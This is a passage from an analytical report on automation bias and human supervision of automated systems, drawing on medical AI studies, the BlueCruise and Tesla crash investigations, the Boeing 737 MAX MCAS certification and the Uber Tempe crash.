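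Very experienced readers also resisted wrong advice in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The study avoids two weaknesses of the other experiments because it used images and compared the same scans with and without AI. But each group had so few readers that one unusually stubborn or trusting person could change the result.

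A study of autism diagnosis found an even sharper contrast, but apparently in only ten decisions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians written records of real children, some with diagnostic suggestions from software. When the software was wrong, clinicians still in training made the right diagnosis 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. The published percentages imply that trainees made four of these decisions and trained clinicians six. With none right out of four, the trainees' true success rate could be as high as 60%. The trained clinicians also did slightly better when the software was wrong than when it was right (67% against 56%), which suggests that chance or differences between the cases affected the results.

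A much larger dermatology study points in the same direction. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI that explained its reasoning in fluent prose. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the study, persuasive explanations made lay people trust the AI whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

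### Errors that mislead experienced clinicians

Most of the wrong advice in these experiments was visible on the screen, so the clinician could examine it and disagree. When an AI misses a cancer, there is no finding to examine, and the reader has to search the whole image for something that the software's output implies is not there.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment on this kind of error, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Most of these readers could find the cancers when working alone. The trade publication AuntMinnie, in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, reports that with AI they looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The main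 failure was therefore probably one of attention, which diagnostic skill alone would not prevent. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary screening.

Written advice can mislead doctors who know that AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians could consult the model's original advice, and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

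Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average across all cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. It may have been even larger for those who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants chose to consult the model.

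The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so the 28 points again combine the harm from errors with the loss of useful help. The trial also doesn't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, and physicians who hadn't might have done worse. But it shows that knowing about AI's weaknesses in general was not enough for these physicians to spot particular errors.

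In a small Italian study, experienced doctors often accepted wrong AI predictions. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten specialists predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed hospital admission. Each specialist saw five right and five wrong predictions, and knew that some were wrong. On average, they agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they accepted every right one, they must also have accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

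This result may be less bad than it sounds. The study counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done with the patient during the pandemic, and some patients could reasonably have been treated either way. The specialists also saw the correct predictions first, which may have built trust. The study did not record what the specialists would have decided alone, so it cannot show how many changed their minds.

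Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label, so its source may matter less than receiving it at all. Doctors who can reject a colleague's wrong advice may therefore be better prepared to reject an AI's, although the experiment did not test that.

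### Pulmonary embolism in practice

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies radiologists in a US hospital system that installed AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. Installation began at some sites in 2019, and about 63,000 of the scans came after the AI's arrival. When the AI detected a possible clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted.

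In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the clots the AI reported. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly stabilised. Throughout, they reported a clot in only 2–3% of the scans where the AI found none.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that the fall in rejections could reflect either learning or growing over-reliance. The rejection rate alone cannot distinguish the two, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, of which 85 show a clot and 15 are false alarms. In the first year, radiologists reject 30 flags, including 14 of the false alarms. Rejections could fall by the second year because the radiologists have learned which flags to trust, or because they now approve 60% of the flags without looking, even though they are just as good at reading scans as before.

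| | First year | Second year, after learning | Second year, 60% approved without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| False alarms caught, out of 15 | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Real clots rejected, out of 85 | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong final answers | 17 | 3 | 15 |

The rejection rate is 12% in both versions of the second year, but one has five times as many wrong final answers as the other. The last column also shows how complacency can go unnoticed. The radiologists catch fewer than half as many of the AI's false alarms as in the first year, but total errors fall slightly because the AI is usually right and they override it less often.

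Disagreement could also have fallen because the software's interface improved over the period, or because some radiologists left and others joined. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that hospitals may also encourage radiologists to go along with the AI, because missing a clot that the software had flagged could lead to a lawsuit. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, but radiologists rejected an AI-reported clot in only 1.7% of all scans, so even a large change in how well they made these decisions would hardly affect overall mortality.

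Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Among those who disagreed most each year (the 95th percentile), the rejection rate fell from about 65% at first to 30% in the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. The rise might mean that some radiologists became more independent after a period of deferring too much to the AI.

Part of this spread is chance, however. A typical radiologist read about five of these scans a month, and the AI flagged roughly one in nine, or about seven a year. If every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting each flag, about four in ten of those with seven flags would reject none in a given year.

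Radiologists' experience had no clear relationship with how often they agreed with the AI. Those who had left medical school at least 21 years earlier accepted 80.6% of its positive findings, and those with six to ten years' experience accepted 87.2%, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The number of scans a radiologist had read made no clear difference either.

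This is consistent with the experiments in which experts were better at resisting wrong advice. In the invented example, a radiologist who rejects 12 false alarms and no clots has the same agreement rate as one who rejects six false alarms and six clots. Experienced radiologists could be much better at telling the AI's errors from its correct findings and still agree with it as often as their colleagues do.

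Radiologists who agree with an AI equally often may be using it in different ways. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. The radiologists who did this least (8% of alerts) and most (45%) both accepted about 81% of positive findings, while a group in between (26%) accepted 91%. The researchers suggest that the least engaged radiologists ignored the AI and relied on their own reading, while the most engaged examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it.

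The data include no independent diagnosis to show which rejections were right, and the closest substitute is a second scan within 30 days. Among patients who had one after a radiologist rejected the AI's finding, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 31% had a clot on the second scan and 65% had none. These percentages imply only about 26 patients, who were probably sicker or more worrying than those who did not return, and a clot can form or dissolve in 30 days. When a radiologist had reported a clot that the AI did not, both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans, but treatment may have dissolved some of those clots.

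The data are even less informative about clots that the AI missed. Radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative findings, but that figure includes every clot that both the radiologist and the AI overlooked. In the eye-tracking experiment, readers with AI missed most of the cancers that the AI had missed, and each of these shared misses would count as agreement in a hospital's records.

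## Is it driving skill or attention that fails in partly automated cars?

Radiologists train for years in the task they supervise, but a driver needs only an ordinary licence to use partial driving automation and has not been tested on how well they monitor a machine. The car usually gives no warning when it misses a hazard, so the driver has to notice both the hazard and the car's failure to react.

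Two fatal crashes in 2024 left unusually detailed records of how drivers behave in this role. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was running hands-free on BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, when it hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph (113 km/h). The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, retrieved data on where the drivers had been looking and reported the results in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

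### How a car infers attention

No sensor can observe attention, so driver monitoring systems measure something that usually accompanies it. Some detect force on the steering wheel, which is weak evidence of attention. Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and it detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

BlueCruise checks both the wheel and the driver's gaze in its hands-required mode. In hands-free mode, which works only on certain mapped motorways at up to 80 mph, it relies on gaze. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head, and software assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument display or the central touchscreen. The system counts only looks at the windscreen as attentive.

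Ford's system shows a warning on the instrument display, usually with a chime, when the driver has looked away for five continuous seconds. If the driver doesn't look up, the alerts intensify, and eventually the car brakes to about 10 km/h or to a stop. Ford designed the system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness.

In the cars that crashed, looking at the windscreen for at least 0.2 seconds normally reset the five-second timer. A driver could therefore keep their eyes off the road for 96% of a journey without an alert, by repeatedly looking away for 4.9 seconds and glancing up for 0.2 seconds. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

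### The two crashes

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.48 p.m. | 3.16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (roadworks) |
| Unobstructed view of the stopped vehicle | about 12 seconds | about 5 seconds |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | touchscreen 4 seconds, road 1 second | windscreen throughout |
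| System's classification of the driver | attentive | attentive |
| Braking or evasive steering by driver or car | none | none |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The driver in San Antonio was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the touchscreen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

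Each of his looks at the screen was shorter than two seconds, the maximum that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), recommends for in-car devices. He also looked at the road at least every two seconds, as the earlier calculation suggested a driver should. But that calculation assumed that each glance was long enough to reveal a problem, and his glances at the road were too short for that.

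The NTSB cites two laboratory studies of how much people can see in such a short time. In Wolfe and others (2019), half of the road scenes contained a hazard, and people needed about 0.25 to 0.45 seconds, depending on their age, to detect hazards with 80% accuracy. In Kosovicheva and others (2022), only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and viewers missed 57% of the hazards. A stopped car on a quiet motorway is even rarer, and a driver, unlike a laboratory volunteer, may not be looking for one.

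The driver had probably missed his best chance before those five seconds began. A car at 74.7 mph that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the rate in the earlier takeover example, needs about 93 metres to stop. A driver who takes two seconds to respond must therefore recognise the danger about 4.8 seconds before he would reach it. The stopped car, a Honda, came into view about 12 seconds before the crash. The alert 8 seconds before the crash means he had been looking away for at least five seconds by then, so he was not watching the road when the Honda appeared. After the alert, he had about three seconds in which to see the Honda and still be able to stop. After that, he could only have steered around it or hit it more slowly.

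His case offers little evidence about skill, because he never tried to brake or steer. He had no crashes or traffic offences on his Texas record, had owned the car since it was new and had driven it more than 11,000 miles. The NTSB ruled out inexperience with the car as a factor and blamed distraction and overreliance on the automation. The evidence for distraction is strong, but that for overreliance is less direct, since drivers also look at navigation screens for too long when they are steering without automation.

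In Philadelphia, the system registered the driver's eyes on the windscreen for the whole five seconds and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph taken by the camera two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB thinks it was probably a phone. Investigators could not examine her phone, and her records show no call or text message at that moment, though she could have been using an app.

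To test the camera, investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot record an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. Its data therefore do not show whether the Philadelphia driver was reading a phone or looking at the road without taking it in.

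She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, above Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test found traces of cannabis. Alcohol impairs skill and judgement as well as attention, so we cannot tell from this crash which failed first.

Her speed also left almost no room to stop. At 71 mph, a driver who takes two seconds to respond and then brakes at the same rate as before needs about 150 metres to stop. The clear view was about 160 metres, and another car may have blocked part of it. At the 45 mph limit, the same driver would need about 74 metres. Even a sober driver watching the road could have crashed at her speed, whereas the San Antonio driver had plenty of time.

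### The drivers who got past

Shortly before each crash, a driver ahead of the Ford avoided the same obstacle. In San Antonio, a woman in a Chevrolet without cruise control quickly changed lanes to get around the Honda. Her estimates of when she did this varied from 5 to 15 seconds before the crash. In Philadelphia, the driver of a Hyundai Genesis swerved around the two stopped cars.

These were ordinary drivers too, so avoiding the obstacles did not take special selection or training. This suggests that the Ford drivers lacked attention, but it doesn't prove it. Nobody measured the skill of any of the four drivers, and the two who swerved may have been more skilled as well as more attentive. Conditions also differed. The Chevrolet driver estimated her speed at 65 to 70 mph, somewhat slower than the Ford, and nobody knows how fast the Genesis was going when its driver saw the obstruction.

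The Genesis driver also lost control after swerving and hit the barriers on both sides of the road, but she was not injured. She had been paying attention and reacted in time to miss the hazard. Her response is the only one in the two cases that may show a limit of driving skill.

### Attention in everyday use

Crash investigations examine failures, so they cannot show how drivers usually behave. For that, NTSB uses studies of people driving with these systems on real roads. Reagan and others (2021, 2025) found that drivers handled phones and in-car devices more when partial automation was on than when they drove manually. Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and others (2021) found that drivers' average and longest looks away from the road were both longer with automation.

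Part of the difference may come from where people use the systems. Drivers relax more in situations they consider less risky, and a straight, empty motorway makes it easy to use automation and tempting to read a message. But the 2025 study by Reagan and others also compared two generations of system from the same carmaker. Drivers did considerably more besides driving with the newer one, which could steer for longer without interruption. That fits Bainbridge's argument that better automation makes the human's remaining job harder.

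Mueller and others (2025) recorded how often drivers took their hands off the wheel in a mode that required them to hold it. The drivers triggered the first warning once every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. Drivers who treat a warning as a routine reminder may not change what they are doing in response. The San Antonio driver received two alerts in the last 30 seconds and returned to the touchscreen after the second.

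NTSB argues that familiarity with a system can reduce attention. Each uneventful journey gives the driver more reason to expect the system to work, and its rare failures do little to correct that expectation until one is serious. More experience with the automation could therefore make a takeover less likely to succeed, even if the driver handles the car as well as before. But NTSB goes too far when it writes that a lack of familiarity played no part in either crash, because it says elsewhere that it could not establish how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise.

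Drivers' beliefs about their cars also vary by make. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed owners of cars with partial automation from three manufacturers (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024). The share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, and more comfortable owners also reported doing more things other than driving. The differences may come from how the systems are designed or marketed, or from who buys each make.

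Looking away from the road also slows drivers' responses once they look back. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens (2007), drivers steered by hand and occasionally faced a hazard that appeared just after they had looked up, about 2.5 seconds from a collision. They responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed after looking inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds, but took 2 seconds and sometimes crashed after looking for more than 1.6 seconds. At 75 mph, a car travels about 17 metres in that extra half second. These drivers already had their hands on the wheel, so someone whose car has been steering itself might well need longer.

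Drivers can look at a hazard and still fail to respond to it. The NTSB cites work by Victor and others (2018) on drivers who detect a hazard but expect the automation to deal with it. A gaze monitor would correctly classify such a driver as watching the road. The driver's error is one of judgement, so an alert to look ahead would not correct it.

As NTSB describes them, these studies compare driving with and without automation, or long looks with short ones, but not takeovers by drivers of high and low measured skill. They give good reason to think that partial automation reduces attention, but they do not show how much better a skilled driver would do after noticing the problem.

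The overall effect on safety is also uncertain. In a 2024 IIHS study, Cicchino compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation and similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic braking. Partial automation did not lower the crash rate. Its benefits and the loss of attention may have cancelled out, or it may have had little effect either way. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems such as BlueCruise.

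### Ford's design and the driver's responsibility

The cars failed to stop partly because of how Ford chose to design its adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that keeps a set speed and distance. Above 65 mph, it does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. At long range, the sensors can misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and Ford was concerned that braking for no reason would endanger the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking was still on, but it needs strong agreement between radar and camera. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary car at night and at high speed.

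In signal detection terms, Ford set a strict criterion. The car rarely brakes unnecessarily, but as a result it misses some real obstacles, which the driver has to catch. The driver would have to know about this rule to know which situations need most care. The owner's manual does not specifically mention it, though it warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system.

Ford tells drivers in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." Neither car had an outstanding safety recall or an open defect investigation, and investigators found no pre-existing mechanical fault. The NTSB agrees that the driver must supervise, and gives the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. But it also found that the system's inability to detect the Honda contributed to the San Antonio crash, and that Ford's poor integration of speed control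 contributed to the Philadelphia crash. Ford's speed-limiting feature was optional with BlueCruise, and even when active it let drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph above the limit.

The agency's main reply to the argument from responsibility is that warnings do not work well enough. If drivers predictably come to rely on a system, its maker should design it with that reliance in mind. Announcing the agency's findings, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said that manufacturers and regulators must design and monitor these technologies to keep all road users safe (NTSB, 2026).

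The two positions are largely compatible. A driver can be legally and morally at fault for reading a phone at 72 mph, and a carmaker can still know that some drivers will do it. A claim that the driver makes the system safe depends on how often drivers will be watching, regardless of who is to blame when they aren't.

NTSB (2026) made six recommendations to Ford and the federal authorities. It wants Ford's new cars to warn drivers after many short distractions in succession, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight, and give alerts early enough to minimize the time drivers spend looking away from the road. It also wants BlueCruise to run only with automatic emergency braking switched on and with tighter limits on speeding. It asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation and to make carmakers record more data about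 these systems.

### Rules for monitoring drivers

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, already sets stricter monitoring requirements for cars seeking its top ratings than Ford's design had to meet.

| | The Fords that crashed | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | not counted | alert at 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
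| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | could count as looking ahead | system must detect it |

With a three-second limit, the San Antonio driver would have received his second warning at least ten seconds before the crash instead of eight. The Honda was already in view by then. None of his looks at the road in the final five seconds would have reset Euro NCAP's count of short distractions. It is uncertain whether he would have watched the road for longer after an earlier warning, given how he responded to the ones he got.

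The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring when NTSB finished its investigation in March 2026, although NHTSA was doing research towards one. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports had both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems, but this did not mean that it could detect either of the lapses in these crashes.

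Better automatic braking would make safety depend less on the driver. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and to brake automatically at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that if a car travelling at 74 mph began braking at the distance a car needs to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, that reduction in speed would cut the probability of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

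European regulators are deciding how widely to allow Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more ambitious system that also requires constant supervision by the driver. The Netherlands approved it in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers such driver-assistance systems. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that an EU-wide vote was due in October. The Dutch regulator had kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, so outsiders could not check what it had assumed about drivers' attention.

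The two American crashes in Popa's article pose the opposite problem to the Ford cases. In October 2025, Tesla Model 3s in Florida and Arizona came to a complete stop in live motorway lanes with a driver-assistance system engaged. Other vehicles struck them, and both Tesla drivers died. A driver in that position has to notice that the car is stopping for no good reason and accelerate before the traffic behind arrives. Tesla redacted the crash descriptions in its NHTSA filings, so the public record does not show whether these drivers had time to do so. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in crashes with similarly redacted records. A system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it.

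### When the driver overrides a working system

In a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026, the driver did intervene. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in a 2025 Model 3, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car left a residential street with a 30 mph limit and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

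Investigators have not yet determined why he pressed the pedal. He may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, which would be a failure in handling the car, or he may have wanted to go faster than the automation would, which would be a failure of judgement. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". If he was unconscious, he made no decision, but the pressure of his foot still overrode the automation.

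Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and he had not entered a plea by mid-July. According to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*, the final report on the cause is expected 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

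## Can a safety case assume that trained operators will respond correctly?

Unlike the drivers in the Ford crashes, airline pilots and the paid operators of test vehicles are trained to supervise automation, and companies rely on that training in their safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument assumes that an operator will correct a failure in time, the system's safety depends on how reliably operators do so.

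### How the assumption enters the argument

In US aircraft certification, the manufacturer makes this argument in a system safety assessment. Engineers list the ways a function could fail and rate each failure by its effects, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. The current guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *AC 25.1309-1B*, allows a "catastrophic" failure about once in a billion flight hours at most, and no single fault may cause one. A "major" failure, which might add to the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control, may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours.

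If engineers expect pilots to correct a nose-down fault within seconds, they can rate it as major rather than catastrophic, even if it would crash the aircraft if nobody intervened. Certification rules then allow the fault to occur 10,000 times as often and to result from a single failed part.

Let λ be the number of such faults per flight hour and *q* the share of crews who fail to recover. Then

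accident rate = λ*q*

If the fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, the accident rate stays at one per billion hours only if *q*, the probability that the crew fails to respond correctly, is at most 1 in 10,000. A simulator test with a few dozen pilots could not establish a probability that low. Manufacturers do not have to establish it, because the FAA considers it infeasible to quantify the probability of crew error. If the signs of the failure are recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the guidance lets the analysis treat the response as successful, which in effect sets *q* to zero.

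### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS was conventional automation that followed a fixed rule, with no machine learning. It moved the stabiliser if the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were retracted and a sensor showed an angle of attack above a set threshold. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

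The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) describes how Boeing expected pilots to respond if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not have. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength, and would immediately trim the aircraft to remove the extra force on the control column. If the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes disconnecting the electric motor with two cutout switches and then trimming by hand. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as "major".

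Boeing also tested pilots in an engineering simulator. The simulator moved the stabiliser as fast and as far as MCAS could, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. But Boeing did not simulate a cause, such as a faulty sensor, so the pilots got none of the alerts that a faulty sensor would also trigger.

On three real flights, a faulty sensor set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, around take-off. It also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's.

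| | Lion Air, previous flight of the same aircraft | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | about 20° | about 20° | about 59° |
| Alerts | stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreements | the same | the same, plus a Master Caution |
| Crew's response | countered several movements, then used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | countered more than 20 movements, but not the last few fully | countered the first movement partly and the second fully, then apparently used the cutout switches |
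| Outcome | landed | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

All three crews noticed that something was wrong and acted, so inattention does not explain the crashes. Understanding the problem was harder. One sensor had caused all the alerts, but they pointed to different problems with different checklists, and the crew that landed worked through three checklists. A stall warning also normally calls for lowering the nose, which MCAS was already doing.

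The formula λ*q* is correct only if *q* describes how crews respond during that failure. Boeing's test measured their response to a simpler event. The sensor fault that activated MCAS also made the activation harder to diagnose.

The one crew that landed countered several movements before using the cutout switches, and then briefly switched the motor back on, so Boeing could not cite that landing as proof that the procedure worked. If only 1 crew in 10,000 failed to recover, the chance of two or more failures in three independent flights would be about 3 in 100 million. Unless many other crews had recovered from the same fault without it being reported, the true failure rate must have been far higher.

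The second crash also suggests that written instructions were not enough. In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the symptoms and instructed pilots to leave the switches set to cutout for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew apparently set the switches to cutout, but the stabiliser was still in a nose-down position, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that someone had restored power to the motor. MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

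The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure and, where pilots might not respond as assumed, change the design, procedures or training. It did not rule out relying on a pilot's response. It also compared these crashes with the 2009 crash of Air France 447, in which ice blocked the airspeed sensors. French investigators found that the succession of failure messages had not helped that crew diagnose the problem.

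The weakness was already known in 2002, when a study by the FAA and industry reported that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

### What has changed in certification

In 2020, Congress required the FAA to review its rules and guidance on human factors in the cockpit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. In August 2024, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* standardised the criteria for safety assessments of aircraft systems, including flight controls.

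The guidance issued that month sets a stricter standard for assumptions about pilots. A manufacturer that relies on a crew's response should verify that the system gives the expected signs of failure, that crews will recognise them, and that crews can reasonably be expected to complete the right action in time. It should consult human factors specialists as well as engineers and pilots. If the crew might not respond as expected, the manufacturer should work out the consequences and decide whether to change the task or the system.

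A manufacturer that tested crews without the alerts that accompany a failure would find it hard to show that they "will, in fact" recognise it. But the guidance says only that complex situations "may need" simulator or flight tests, so specialists' opinions can be enough. Once the manufacturer has made these checks, the guidance still treats the crew's response as certain.

Test results also depend on who is tested. A manufacturer's test pilots know the aircraft well and expect things to go wrong. GAMA (2023), a report by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, listed response times and the choice of representative pilots among the topics that needed work. The association followed it in December 2025 with *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests*. The FAA is also examining manufacturers' assumptions about response times more widely, according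 to its *Certification Reform Efforts*.

Regulators still rely on pilots when judging whether a fault is acceptable. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FAA cleared a navigation software problem in the 737 MAX 10. The agency said that pilots remain in control when the problem occurs. That argument is reasonable if pilots can easily see the fault and have time to respond, which was not true of MCAS.

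### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

The pilots of the 737 MAX were attentive but faced a confusing failure. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo test vehicle running Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle's operator had a much simpler task than the pilots had, but was not watching the road.

The operator's main job was to watch the road and the automation and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet, but she made no entries in the last 19 minutes. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the operator as the primary countermeasure in an emergency, and Uber's design left little else to prevent a crash.

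The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. As a result, it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Because of concerns about false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, and to give the operator no alert during the delay. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

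Uber also disabled the Volvo's emergency braking during tests because the two systems' radars could interfere and their braking commands could conflict. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and it streamed a television programme throughout the journey. A camera recorded her looking down towards that area for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left.

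Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. The operator had completed three weeks of training, which included a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB ruled out her licensing, experience and knowledge of the system as factors. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

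Earlier in the same journey, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she successfully took control three seconds later. She could respond when the system asked her to take over, but in the fatal failure it didn't alert her until it was too late.

The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The gaze record is stronger evidence for this than the crash alone, because it shows how little she monitored an experimental system that was expected to fail. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. But choosing to watch television at work is also a breach of duty, and some operators might do it however reliable the car was, so the record cannot show how much of her behaviour came from trust in the automation.

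Uber could have discovered the problem from the operator-facing cameras in its cars, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. If her behaviour that evening was typical, a supervisor who checked five random moments of video from the moving car would have had an 87% chance of seeing her looking down at least once. That would have justified a closer check, though it would not have proved that she was using a phone.

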